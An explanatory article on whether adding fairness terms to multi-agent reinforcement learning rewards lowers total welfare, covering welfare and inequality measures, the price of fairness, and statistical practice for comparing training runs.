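# Does rewarding fairness among learning agents lower their total welfare? The experiments and how they measure it

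## Total welfare, the worst-off agent and equality: what is being compared

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that brought it more reward. The agents might be traffic lights along one road or schedulers competing for one server. Agents that each learn from their own reward can end up with very unequal results, so some designers add a fairness term to the reward, such as a bonus for helping whichever agent has least or a penalty for getting ahead of the others.

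Adding a fairness term to the agents' reward might lower the group's total welfare. Researchers have tested this in simulation since 2018, and their results look contradictory. In some experiments the fair agents collect less in total than agents without the fairness term, and in others they collect a good deal more. Much of the contradiction comes from differences in which agents the experimenters compared the fair ones with and which measure they used.

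### Agents, rewards and social dilemmas

The standard model is the Markov game. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) define it as a set of agents, a set of environment states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all agents' actions, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $G_i=\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$.

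Agent $i$'s reward depends on what all the agents do, so its best policy depends on the other agents' policies. The usual stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy.

A Nash equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Imagine three agents picking apples in an orchard where fruit grows back only near fruit still on the tree. Any apple an agent leaves hanging is one that a neighbour can take, so each agent does best by picking everything within reach, and when all three do so the orchard dies. This is a social dilemma: each agent gains by acting selfishly, and all lose if everyone does. (Harvest, a test game that many of the experiments use, works roughly like this; in its companion Cleanup the neglected resource is a river that somebody has to clean.)

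### Changing the reward, with and without changing the goal

Adding an extra term to the environment's reward is called reward shaping. Designers originally used it to speed up learning, not to promote fairness, but they soon found that the extra rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel, and the designer adds 1 for every step towards the destination. If there is no penalty for stepping backwards, the robot can earn more by moving back and forth forever than by delivering the parcel.

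Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of hint that avoids this. Assign a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and pay the agent

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

whenever it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back forfeits it. Now add up these payments over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$, discounting each one. The first contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, the second $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$.

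*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that the starting state does not depend on the policy, and that the other term vanishes in an endless task with $\gamma<1$ and a bounded potential. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. In a task that ends, setting the potential of all final states to zero gives the same guarantee. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other additive term may make an inferior policy come out best unless one assumes more about the environment. The classical guarantee also requires the potential to stay fixed over time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses this condition because so many current methods adjust the extra reward while the agent is learning.

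With several learners, the result is weaker. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based terms do not change a game's Nash equilibria. But a game can have several equilibria, some much better than others. The extra reward changes what the agents try early in training, which can change the equilibrium they settle into and therefore their total welfare.

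Fairness terms are usually not harmless in this sense, and most could not serve their purpose if they were. For example, a penalty applied at every step in proportion to the gap between an agent and its neighbours accumulates for as long as the gap lasts, and no later reward offsets it.

A bonus for raising the lowest agent's outcome can have the form of potential-based shaping but lack its guarantee. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the lowest outcome so far and set $\gamma=1$, so that the bonus is $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Over an episode, these bonuses add up to the final minimum less the starting minimum, and the final minimum depends on how the agents played. Setting the last potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but only by taking back the whole bonus on the last step. An agent that keeps the bonus pursues its own return plus some weight on the minimum. Shaping theory doesn't guarantee anything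 about the total when agents pursue this different goal.

### Measuring an outcome

Suppose the three agents in the orchard can end the day in one of four ways. The numbers of apples per agent are invented.

- A is (12, 6, 3). The orchard survives and the agent with the best plot picks most.
- B is (8, 7, 5). The orchard survives and the agents share the plots, losing a little time in walking between them.
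- C is (4, 4, 4). Every agent stops at four, and good fruit rots on the tree.
- D is (6, 2, 1). Everybody grabs, and the orchard dies.

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s outcome, $n$ is the number of agents and $\bar{x}$ is the mean outcome. Total welfare, which papers also call efficiency, social welfare or collective return, is the sum $\sum_i x_i$. Some papers report the average $\bar{x}$ instead, which ranks outcomes identically when the group size is fixed. The minimum outcome is $\min_i x_i$, and the rule of maximizing it is called maximin, which philosophers associate with John Rawls.

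Two common indices measure inequality alone. The Gini index averages the gaps between all pairs of agents and divides by twice the mean:

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every agent gets the same amount. If outcomes are non-negative, its maximum is $(n-1)/n$, reached when one agent takes everything, so the maximum is about 0.67 for three agents and 0.99 for a hundred. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, $\sigma/\bar{x}$. Neither index depends on scale, so doubling every agent's harvest leaves both unchanged.

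Welfare functions, by contrast, turn all the outcomes into one score that can reflect both the size of the harvest and its division. Nash welfare is the product $\prod_i x_i$. (Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use its $n$-th root, the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking.) The generalized Gini welfare function sorts the outcomes from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$, and takes a weighted sum

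$$\sum_i w_i\,x_{(i)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

so that the lowest outcome counts most. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose it because it rises whenever some agent gains and none loses, and also rises when a richer agent gives to a poorer one without overtaking it in the wrong direction. Economists call the second property the Pigou-Dalton principle. Putting all the weight on the lowest outcome would give the minimum, and equal weights would give the average. For three agents the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 have a convenient property: the score then equals the mean multiplied by (1 − Gini). The last column below uses them.

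| Outcome | Total | Minimum | Gini | Coefficient of variation | Nash welfare (product) | Generalized Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (12, 6, 3) | 21 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 216 | 5.0 |
| B (8, 7, 5) | 20 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 280 | 6.0 |
| C (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 4.0 |
| D (6, 2, 1) | 9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 12 | 1.9 |

A has the highest total. B has the highest minimum and scores best on both welfare functions that weigh the size of the total against how equally it is divided. C scores best on equality, even though every agent is better off in B, because an inequality index does not measure how much there was to share.

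The alpha-fair family puts several of these measures on one dial:

$$W_\alpha(x)=\begin{cases}\sum_i \dfrac{x_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1\\[2mm] \sum_i \log x_i & \alpha=1\end{cases}$$

At $\alpha=0$ it is the sum. At $\alpha=1$ it ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Engineers who allocate network capacity call this case proportional fairness. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the ranking approaches that of the minimum. The "p-mean" functions that Fan and colleagues describe give the same rankings with $p=1-\alpha$.

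In the orchard, A leads at $\alpha=0$ and B overtakes it before $\alpha=0.4$, so fairly mild aversion to inequality is enough to prefer B. C also overtakes A near $\alpha=4.5$, which is less comfortable, because a designer choosing between A and C with $\alpha$ set that high would give up 9 of 21 apples to raise the worst-off agent from 3 to 4.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, list four axioms for choosing a welfare function and prove that, up to rescaling of the score, only Nash welfare satisfies them all. The minimum fails the axiom that the score must rise whenever some agent gains and none loses, because it gives A a score of 3, the same as it would give (3, 3, 3). The generalized Gini function satisfies that axiom but fails another, under which only the ratios between an agent's outcomes may matter. The proof relies heavily on this second axiom, and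 one can reasonably reject it. It requires that multiplying one agent's harvest by ten in all four outcomes leave their ranking unchanged. That is sensible if each agent's outcome is measured in private units that nobody can compare. But if the units are apples or years of life, one wants to compare the size of one agent's gain with the size of another's loss.

Nash welfare, the product of the agents' outcomes, also has practical defects. It is zero if any agent gets nothing, however well the rest do, and two negative outcomes multiply to a positive number.

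### The highest total and the actual starting point

In the orchard, A and B lie on the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes in which no agent can gain without another losing. C and D lie inside the frontier, so at least one agent could gain without any other losing.

A has the highest total of any outcome, so by definition no fairness term can raise the total above A's. A term that moves the agents from A to B lowers the total by 1 apple in 21, about 5%. At best, a fairness term leaves the total unchanged, which is sometimes possible. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi describe a repeated game in which two players each choose between a film and a ballet. If they choose differently, both get nothing. If they agree, the one who prefers that outing gets 2 and the other gets 1. Over ten rounds, the players get 20 and 10 if they always choose the same outing, or 15 each if they alternate, so the total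 is 30 either way.

Self-interested learners in a social dilemma may well end up at D. Moving from D to B more than doubles the total, from 9 to 20, and raises the minimum from 1 to 5. This is consistent with the arithmetic in the previous paragraph. The total rises because the agents at D were wasting most of the orchard, and a reward term that depended on their neighbours' harvest happened to stop the waste.

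This was not inevitable, because the agents could also have reached equality from D by levelling down to (1, 1, 1), which has a Gini index of 0 and a total of 3. When self-interested learners fall short of the frontier, adding a fairness term can raise or lower the total, and only an experiment can show which.

Whether C counts as an improvement depends on the baseline. It has a third more apples in total than D and four times the minimum, but 43% fewer apples in total than A. Two papers could therefore report opposite conclusions about identical agents that reach C, and both be correct, if one used D as the baseline and the other used A.

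Many experiments use a comparison group that sits somewhere between these two: agents trained to maximise the group's total. It is tempting to treat such agents as though they were at A, and to conclude that fairness can only cost something relative to them. But the arithmetic covers the best possible policy, and trained agents only approximate it, in hard games often badly. If a fairness term leads the agents to explore differently, as Devlin and Kudenko observed with potential-based terms, then fair agents can end up with a higher total than agents that were trained for nothing else. A result of that kind is evidence about the training method as much as about fairness. (Whether a measured gap is more than luck is a separate matter, for statistical tests.)

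### How large the loss can be

For the comparison with the highest total, theory can say more than "never positive". Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, defined the price of fairness as the share of the highest attainable total that a fair rule gives up:

$$\text{price of fairness}=\frac{\text{highest total}-\text{total under the fair rule}}{\text{highest total}}$$

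In the orchard both maximin and Nash welfare select B, so the price is 1/21 for either. To bound the price in general, Bertsimas and colleagues considered a planner who can choose any point in a convex set of outcomes (roughly, one in which the planner can also mix any two options) where every agent, if served alone, could reach the same maximum. Under those conditions the price is at most

$$1-\frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n}\ \text{ for proportional fairness,}\qquad 1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\ \text{ for maximin.}$$

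| Agents | Proportional fairness, at most | Maximin, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

Cao, Ding and Granot (*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, 2023) later showed that the first formula is exact only when $n$ is a square number. For two agents, the true ceiling under proportional fairness is 6.7%. The value for four agents and the maximin formula are still correct.

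A small example shows where the loss comes from. Four agents share one hour of a server, and each has one job to finish. Two of the jobs take half an hour and two take a full hour, and a partly finished job counts in proportion. The highest possible total is 2 jobs, reached by serving only the two quick agents. Proportional fairness gives each agent a quarter of an hour, which completes half of each quick job and a quarter of each slow one. The total is 1.5 jobs, a loss of 25%, which is exactly the ceiling. Maximin brings every agent to a third of a job, for a total of 1.33 and a loss of 33%. Maximin loses more because it gives more server time to the slow agents, who complete less of a job in the same time.

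These are worst cases, built by choosing the most unfavourable set of options, and the loss in real problems can be much smaller. Cao and colleagues cite work on kidney exchange in which the loss was small. They also show that the worst-case loss is larger when agents differ in the most they could achieve, and largest when one agent could achieve a great deal and all the others very little. This matters for experiments that give agents unequal skill.

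The bounds also assume a planner who can pick an outcome directly, whereas learning agents have to find one. If the agents are stuck at D, the distance between A and B is irrelevant.

### Inequality indices and the information they drop

In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, a paper at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) object to the habit of reporting fairness as a single index, because it doesn't show which agents do badly and when. The Gini index of (12, 6, 3), for example, is the same whichever agent has the 12. Two groups can also have nearly the same index when many agents in one are slightly off the average and a few in the other are far from it.

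Their experiments also contain an example of outcome C. Four agents shared one server, and agents acting at random kept it busy only 16% of the time, with a coefficient of variation of 0.26. Independent learners kept it busy 99% of the time, with a coefficient of 1.56, because some agents hardly ever got access to the server. Judged by the coefficient alone, random behaviour is much fairer. It did leave the worst-off agent slightly better off (0.03 against 0.00), but it was equal mostly because almost all the agents got very little.

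As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose ignoring differences within a band around the mean. Outcome A has a mean of 7, so a 20% band runs from 5.6 to 8.4. The first agent is 3.6 above the band, the second is inside it, and the third is 2.6 below it. Listing these distances for each agent is an improvement because it shows who is affected.

The summary score they then compute is more doubtful. It measures how unevenly the excesses are spread over the agents, and it treats excess above the band the same as excess below it. Two agents are always equally far from their mean, so the score for a pair is zero even if one agent takes everything.

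The Gini index can also depend on whether a study averages each agent's outcomes across episodes before computing the index, or computes it for each episode and then averages the results. Suppose the agents play three episodes that all end like A. If each agent gets the same payoff every time, the index is 0.29 by either method. If they take turns, each averages 7, and the index is 0 when computed from the averages but still 0.29 when computed episode by episode.

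Fan and colleagues make the same point about Nash welfare. A policy that flips a coin and gives one user 1 and the other 0 looks fair on average, at (0.5, 0.5), but leaves one user with nothing in every episode. They therefore optimise the welfare of each episode. Averaging each agent's returns first is reasonable if agents can tolerate getting nothing in some episodes, as when people take turns at a film, but not if getting nothing means starving.

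Finally, the Gini index and the coefficient of variation both divide by the mean, which makes them unreliable when outcomes can be negative, as in games that penalise agents or deduct reward for moves. Outcomes of (5, −2, −2) have a mean of 0.33 and a Gini index of 4.7, far above the supposed maximum of 1. If the first agent gets 2 less, the mean turns negative and the index drops to −3.3, which is meaningless. Adding a constant to every agent's outcome also distorts the index, though less obviously. If each agent in D had started the day with ten apples and the experimenters had counted them, the Gini index would have been 0.09 instead of 0.37, even though the differences between agents would have been the same.

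## How a difference in welfare is tested

Suppose agents with a fairness term collect 97 apples on average and the baseline agents collect 100. The fairness term may have caused the difference, or the baseline agents may have been lucky. To judge which, a reader needs to know how much the total varies between training runs of the same method and how many runs the experimenters did.

### Training runs, episodes and time steps

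Chance affects these simulations at three levels. Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the agents' initial neural networks and the actions they happen to try. The same method can therefore produce agents that leave fruit on the tree in one run and agents that strip it in another. After training, the agents play a number of evaluation episodes, which differ in details such as where the fruit grows. The harvest also varies between time steps within an episode.

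Time steps are weak evidence, because what happens at one step depends heavily on the step before. Episodes are better, but all the episodes of one run involve the same trained agents. A thousand of them show very precisely how those agents perform. They don't show how the next group would turn out if someone repeated the training, and "this fairness term lowers total welfare" is a claim about training with the term. (Someone who plans to deploy one particular set of trained agents, and never to retrain them, can reasonably rely on episodes alone.)

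Let $\sigma_R$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation between episodes of the same run. With $R$ runs of $E$ episodes each, the standard error of the group's mean, which is its typical distance from the mean that endless runs would give, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{R\,E}}.$$

Extra episodes shrink only the second term. If $\sigma_R=10$ and $\sigma_E=20$, with a baseline total of 100, one run of 2,000 episodes has a standard error of 10.0. Ten runs of 200 episodes, which require the same amount of evaluation, have a standard error of 3.2. Treating the 2,000 episodes of a single run as 2,000 separate trainings would give $20/\sqrt{2000}=0.45$, which is too small by a factor of 22. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication.

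It has a large effect on tests. The $t$ statistic divides the gap between two means by the standard error of that gap. For two groups of $n$ observations with equal spread it is

$$t=d\sqrt{n/2},$$

where $d$ is the gap measured in standard deviations. By the usual 5% convention, a gap is significant when $t$ is beyond about 2 in either direction. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, played 2,000 test episodes and reported $d=0.11$ for how long the episodes lasted. With $n=2000$ per group, a $d$ of 0.11 gives $t\approx3.5$, which is overwhelming. With $n=10$ it gives $t\approx0.25$, which is nothing.

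The second figure is only a rough guide, because $d$ depends on whether the gap is divided by the spread between runs or between episodes. In the example above, a gap of 2.2 apples is 0.11 standard deviations across episodes and 0.22 across runs. With ten runs per group, the larger value would give $t\approx0.5$, still far below 2.

Some recent papers state which units they count as replicates. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies language models trained on random rewards, counts training seeds and notes that 200 evaluation questions are not equivalent to 200 seeds. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) warns that its intervals reflect variation across episodes, not across its eight seeds. If a paper doesn't specify the unit, the reader has to work out from the reported $n$ what the experimenters counted.

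### P-values and ranks

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods performed the same. It is not the probability that they perform the same. With a threshold of 5%, about one in twenty comparisons between identical methods will come out significant.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) report such a case in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They compared two sets of five training runs of the same algorithm on a simulated running robot. Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spread, gave p = 0.031 even though the algorithm was identical in both sets. When they repeatedly split a larger set of runs of one algorithm into two groups of five, the test produced false alarms slightly more often than the intended 5%.

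Papers on fairness sometimes use the Mann-Whitney U test instead, because it doesn't assume that outcomes follow a bell curve. It ranks the outcomes of both groups together and compares the ranks. Equivalently, it pairs every fair run with every baseline run and counts how often the fair run did better, regardless of how much better.

For total welfare, the amount collected matters. Suppose the baseline agents collect 20 apples in each of ten runs. The fair agents collect 21 in nine runs, but in the tenth they kill the orchard and collect nothing. The fair agents collect more in 90 of the 100 possible pairs of runs, and the Mann-Whitney test favours the fairness term with p below 0.001. But their mean is 18.9, lower than the baseline's 20. Welch's test on the same data finds no clear difference in means ($t=-0.5$), which is reasonable because the fair agents' lower mean depends on a single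 run.

Woodgate and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney test and found a difference with $d=0.11$ significant, but not the larger difference in total berries eaten ($d=0.14$). A t-test on equally large samples would have given the difference in berries the lower p-value.

The rank test is sound if both groups' outcomes have distributions of the same shape, because a shift in ranks is then also a shift in means. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated a case where the shapes differ, comparing a skewed distribution with a symmetric one that had the same median. The test reported a difference far too often, and even more often as the samples grew. This could well happen in fairness experiments, because a fairness term that prevents occasional collapses removes the lower tail of the distribution and so changes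 its shape. The test also fails with very small samples. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test, with a threshold stricter than 5% (for example 1%) because it also produces too many false positives.

### Cohen's d

With enough observations, even a trivial gap becomes significant, so many papers also report an effect size. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

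$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Woodgate and colleagues use the customary labels: negligible below 0.2, small from 0.2, medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as the values for "small", "medium" and "large" effects. In *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988), he warned that these labels are relative to the field and research method, and recommended his values only for researchers with no better basis for judging an effect.

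Simulations add a further difficulty, because the designer's choices affect the standard deviation. In an orchard game, these include the number of trees, whether they stand in the same places every time and how long an episode lasts. When psychologists measure a difference in people's memory, by contrast, the standard deviation reflects how much people vary, which no experimenter chose. With a standard deviation of 20, the earlier gap of 2.2 apples gives a $d$ of 0.11, a "negligible" effect. If the designer fixes the starting positions and the standard deviation drops to 4, $d$ becomes 0.55 and the effect "medium", though the fairness term still reduces the harvest by 2.2 apples in 100.

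Averaging has a similar effect. If each observation is a run's average over 200 episodes, most of the variation between episodes disappears from the denominator, and $d$ rises. Values of $d$ from two papers are therefore comparable only if their simulations are similarly random and both papers use the same unit of observation. The percentage change in total welfare, reported with an interval, avoids both problems, provided the total has a meaningful zero.

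### When a drop in welfare is not significant

A small experiment can easily miss a large drop in total welfare. A paper may therefore report that a fairness term raised the minimum outcome with "no significant drop" in total welfare without having shown that welfare was unaffected. Suppose total welfare averages 100 with the baseline agents and 92 with the fair agents, with five runs per group and a standard deviation of 10 between runs. The drop is not significant (p = 0.24), but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −22.6 to +6.6. The data are compatible both with no loss and with a loss of more than a fifth of total welfare.

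The chance that a test detects a real difference is its power. Colas and colleagues estimated it in their 2019 guide by drawing thousands of samples from two bell curves and applying Welch's test at the 5% level:

| Runs per group | Power at d = 0.5 | Power at d = 1 | Power at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | not simulated |
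| 30 | 48% | 97% | not simulated |

If the standard deviation across runs is 10% of the baseline, $d=0.5$ corresponds to a 5% loss. An experiment with five runs per group would fail to detect that loss about 91% of the time.

To show that a loss is small, experimenters first fix a margin $\delta$, the largest loss they would regard as unimportant. The data must then reject the hypothesis that the loss is $\delta$ or more. This is a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test must also reject a gain of $\delta$ or more, so it consists of two one-sided tests. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) carries out both with a single confidence interval. At the 5% level, the two methods are equivalent exactly when the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. For non-inferiority at the same level, only the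 lower end of that interval has to stay above $-\delta$. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets a stricter standard for non-inferiority, a one-sided test at 2.5%, which corresponds to the 95% interval.

*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, counts two methods as equivalent if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within a margin of 3 percentage points, and as different if it lies wholly outside. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. In a test of total welfare with five runs per group and a standard deviation of 10 apples, the 90% interval extends about 12 apples to either side of the observed difference, so no result could establish equivalence within 5 apples. In a very large experiment, a drop can be statistically significant and still acceptably small. With 500 runs per group and an observed loss of 2 apples, the 95% interval for the change runs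 from about −3.2 to −0.8, so the fairness term does lower total welfare, but by less than 5%.

Experimenters have to choose the margin by judgment, because it cannot be derived statistically. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) describes the margin in medicine as the greatest loss of effectiveness that an investigator would accept in return for other benefits, such as lower cost or fewer side effects. With a fairness term, the benefit is a better outcome for the worst-off agent, and the margin is the largest share of total welfare that one would give up for it. People can disagree about this number, but experimenters who choose it after seeing the results can make almost any loss look unimportant.

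### How many runs are enough

Suppose the experimenters want to rule out a 5% loss on a baseline of 100, and the standard deviation between runs is 10. They use a one-sided 5% test and want an 80% chance of success if the fairness term in fact costs nothing. The number of runs per group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{0.95}+z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\,(1.645+0.842)^2\times 10^2}{5^2}\approx 50.$$

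The two $z$ values are points on the standard bell curve, one for the 5% error rate and one for the 80% power. Each group needs 50 training runs, so the experiment takes 100 in total.

The number of runs needed per group depends heavily on the inputs. With a margin of 10%, 13 are enough. If the standard deviation is doubled instead, the number rises to about 200. If the true loss from the fairness term is 2 apples, it is only 3 apples short of the margin, and about 138 runs are needed. An equivalence test, which also has to rule out a gain, needs 69 even if the true difference is zero.

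Nearly the same formula gives the number of runs needed to detect a gap, with the gap in place of $\delta$ and 1.96 in place of 1.645 because the test is two-sided. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates this number for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per group, compared with 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

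The standard deviation in these formulas measures variation between training runs, and experimenters have to estimate it from a pilot study. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas and colleagues show that an estimate from five runs can easily be 40% too low. In their example, an error of that size reduces the calculated number of runs needed from 17 to 7. They advise using at least 20 pilot runs and then training more agents than the formula prescribes.

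### Intervals, trimmed averages and many tests

The bootstrap computes a confidence interval without assuming a bell curve. Given ten runs, one draws ten at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. To compare two groups, one resamples both and records the difference between their means each time. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained each variant on the same 50 seeds. It resampled the 50 differences between same-seed runs 50,000 times. Matching seeds removes some noise if a seed produces similar conditions for both variants.

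With ten runs of a single game, an interval based on Welch's test is safer than a bootstrap interval. Colas and colleagues warn in their 2019 guide against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs, because a small sample represents the range of possible outcomes poorly. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but notes that it needs more data to give tight intervals. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that bootstrap intervals work well with as few as ten runs per game, but they pooled 260 scores from 26 Atari games, resampling each game's runs separately. Most fairness experiments use one or two games, so the 2019 warning is more relevant to them.

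Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less affected by extreme scores than the ordinary mean and varies less from sample to sample than the median. This makes it better for comparing algorithms across many games, but it can hide the failures that matter most for total welfare. Suppose that in six of eight runs the agents settle at 20 apples, and in the other two they destroy the orchard and end with 9. The mean is 17.25, but the interquartile mean is 20 because both failures fall in the discarded quarter. If a fairness term prevented those failures and all eight runs ended at 20, the interquartile mean would not change. A paper that uses it should also report either the ordinary mean or a performance profile, a curve showing the fraction of runs above each score, which Agarwal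 and colleagues also propose.

Fairness experiments tend to involve many tests, since they measure the total, the minimum and an inequality index, often for several kinds of outcome. Seven measures in two games require 14 tests. If the fairness term had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0036 here. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies Holm's method separately within seven families of related tests and again across all 290. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among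 the results declared significant.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes any difference harder to detect, including a drop in welfare. This guards against false claims that fairness helped, but it also makes it easier to claim that welfare did not significantly fall. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem because the claim then requires a significant result. A paper needs no correction to claim that the minimum rose and the total fell by less than 5%, provided it makes this combined claim only when both tests succeed.

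### Comparing whole curves

A fairness term usually has a weight that determines how strongly it influences the agents. An experiment with a single weight yields one pair of numbers, such as a total of 94 and a minimum of 18, and that is often too little for a comparison. Suppose a rival method gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| Weight of the fairness term | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
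| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 17 |
| 1 | 92 | 21 |
| 2 | 80 | 23 |

The first method has a higher total and a lower minimum than the rival at weight 1, but this may not mean that it strikes a different balance. Plotting the rival's four points, with the total on one axis and the minimum on the other, suggests that the rival should pass through a total of 94 with a minimum of about 19.4 between weights 0.5 and 1. If it does, the rival is better for the worst-off agent without lowering the total, and the first method has no advantage at this point.

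Such a curve also shows how the total changes as the weight increases. In a social dilemma, a small weight might raise the total by stopping the agents from stripping the orchard, while a large one might lower it by making them harvest too little. Two papers that each tested only one weight could therefore report opposite effects of the same fairness term.

A curve requires many training runs. The table above, with 50 runs per point, represents 200. If experimenters try many weights and publish the best, part of its advantage will be luck, so they should train the chosen setting again with new seeds. They should also tune the baseline as much as the fair method, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists among its minimum requirements for reproducible work. The plotted points show only what these algorithms learned, and the efficient frontier of the game may lie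 well beyond them.

### Recommendations since 2017 and current practice

Much of this advice goes back to Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two sets of five and got strikingly different learning curves, with an average p-value of 0.0016 over training. This is persuasive evidence that five runs are too few, but the p-value is hard to take at face value. Ten runs can be split into two sets of five in 126 ways, so a permutation test, which measures the share of those splits with a gap at least as large as the observed one, could not have returned a p-value below about 0.008.

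Henderson and colleagues did not say how many runs are needed, but suggested using power analysis to find out. A year later, Colas and colleagues explained how to do this, using an example in which two variants of an algorithm scored 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs each. Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that with five runs, the test had a 51% chance of missing a difference of that size, and that ten runs would reduce this to 19%. With ten runs, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

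Agarwal and colleagues doubted that more runs alone would be enough, because training on large benchmarks takes so much computation. They ran five published Atari algorithms 100 times each and found that median scores needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable, while most papers had used three or five. To learn more from a few runs, they pooled results across games and reported intervals. They also rejected labeling results "significant" or "not significant", because readers take a non-significant result as evidence of no effect and a significant one as evidence of an important effect. An interval avoids both mistakes if the reader has some idea of how large a loss of welfare would matter.

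Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues extended the criticism to multi-agent learning in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022). They examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Published scores for one popular algorithm differed widely even on the same version of the same game with similar training time, so it is better to retrain a baseline than to copy its score from an earlier paper. They also showed that selecting tasks can hide a difference between algorithms. One algorithm clearly beat another on 14 battle scenarios from the game StarCraft, but the difference vanished on a plausible selection of six of them.

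Gorsane and colleagues propose a protocol with ten independent training runs and 32 evaluation episodes at regular intervals. It only partly suits fairness experiments because they designed it for agents that share one reward, so it tracks a single return, not how returns are distributed among agents. It also evaluates the best joint policy found during training, and choosing that policy by its return favours the agents' total over their minimum. For a single game, it computes the confidence interval over evaluation episodes, which does not capture variation between training runs. It resamples the runs only when it combines several games.

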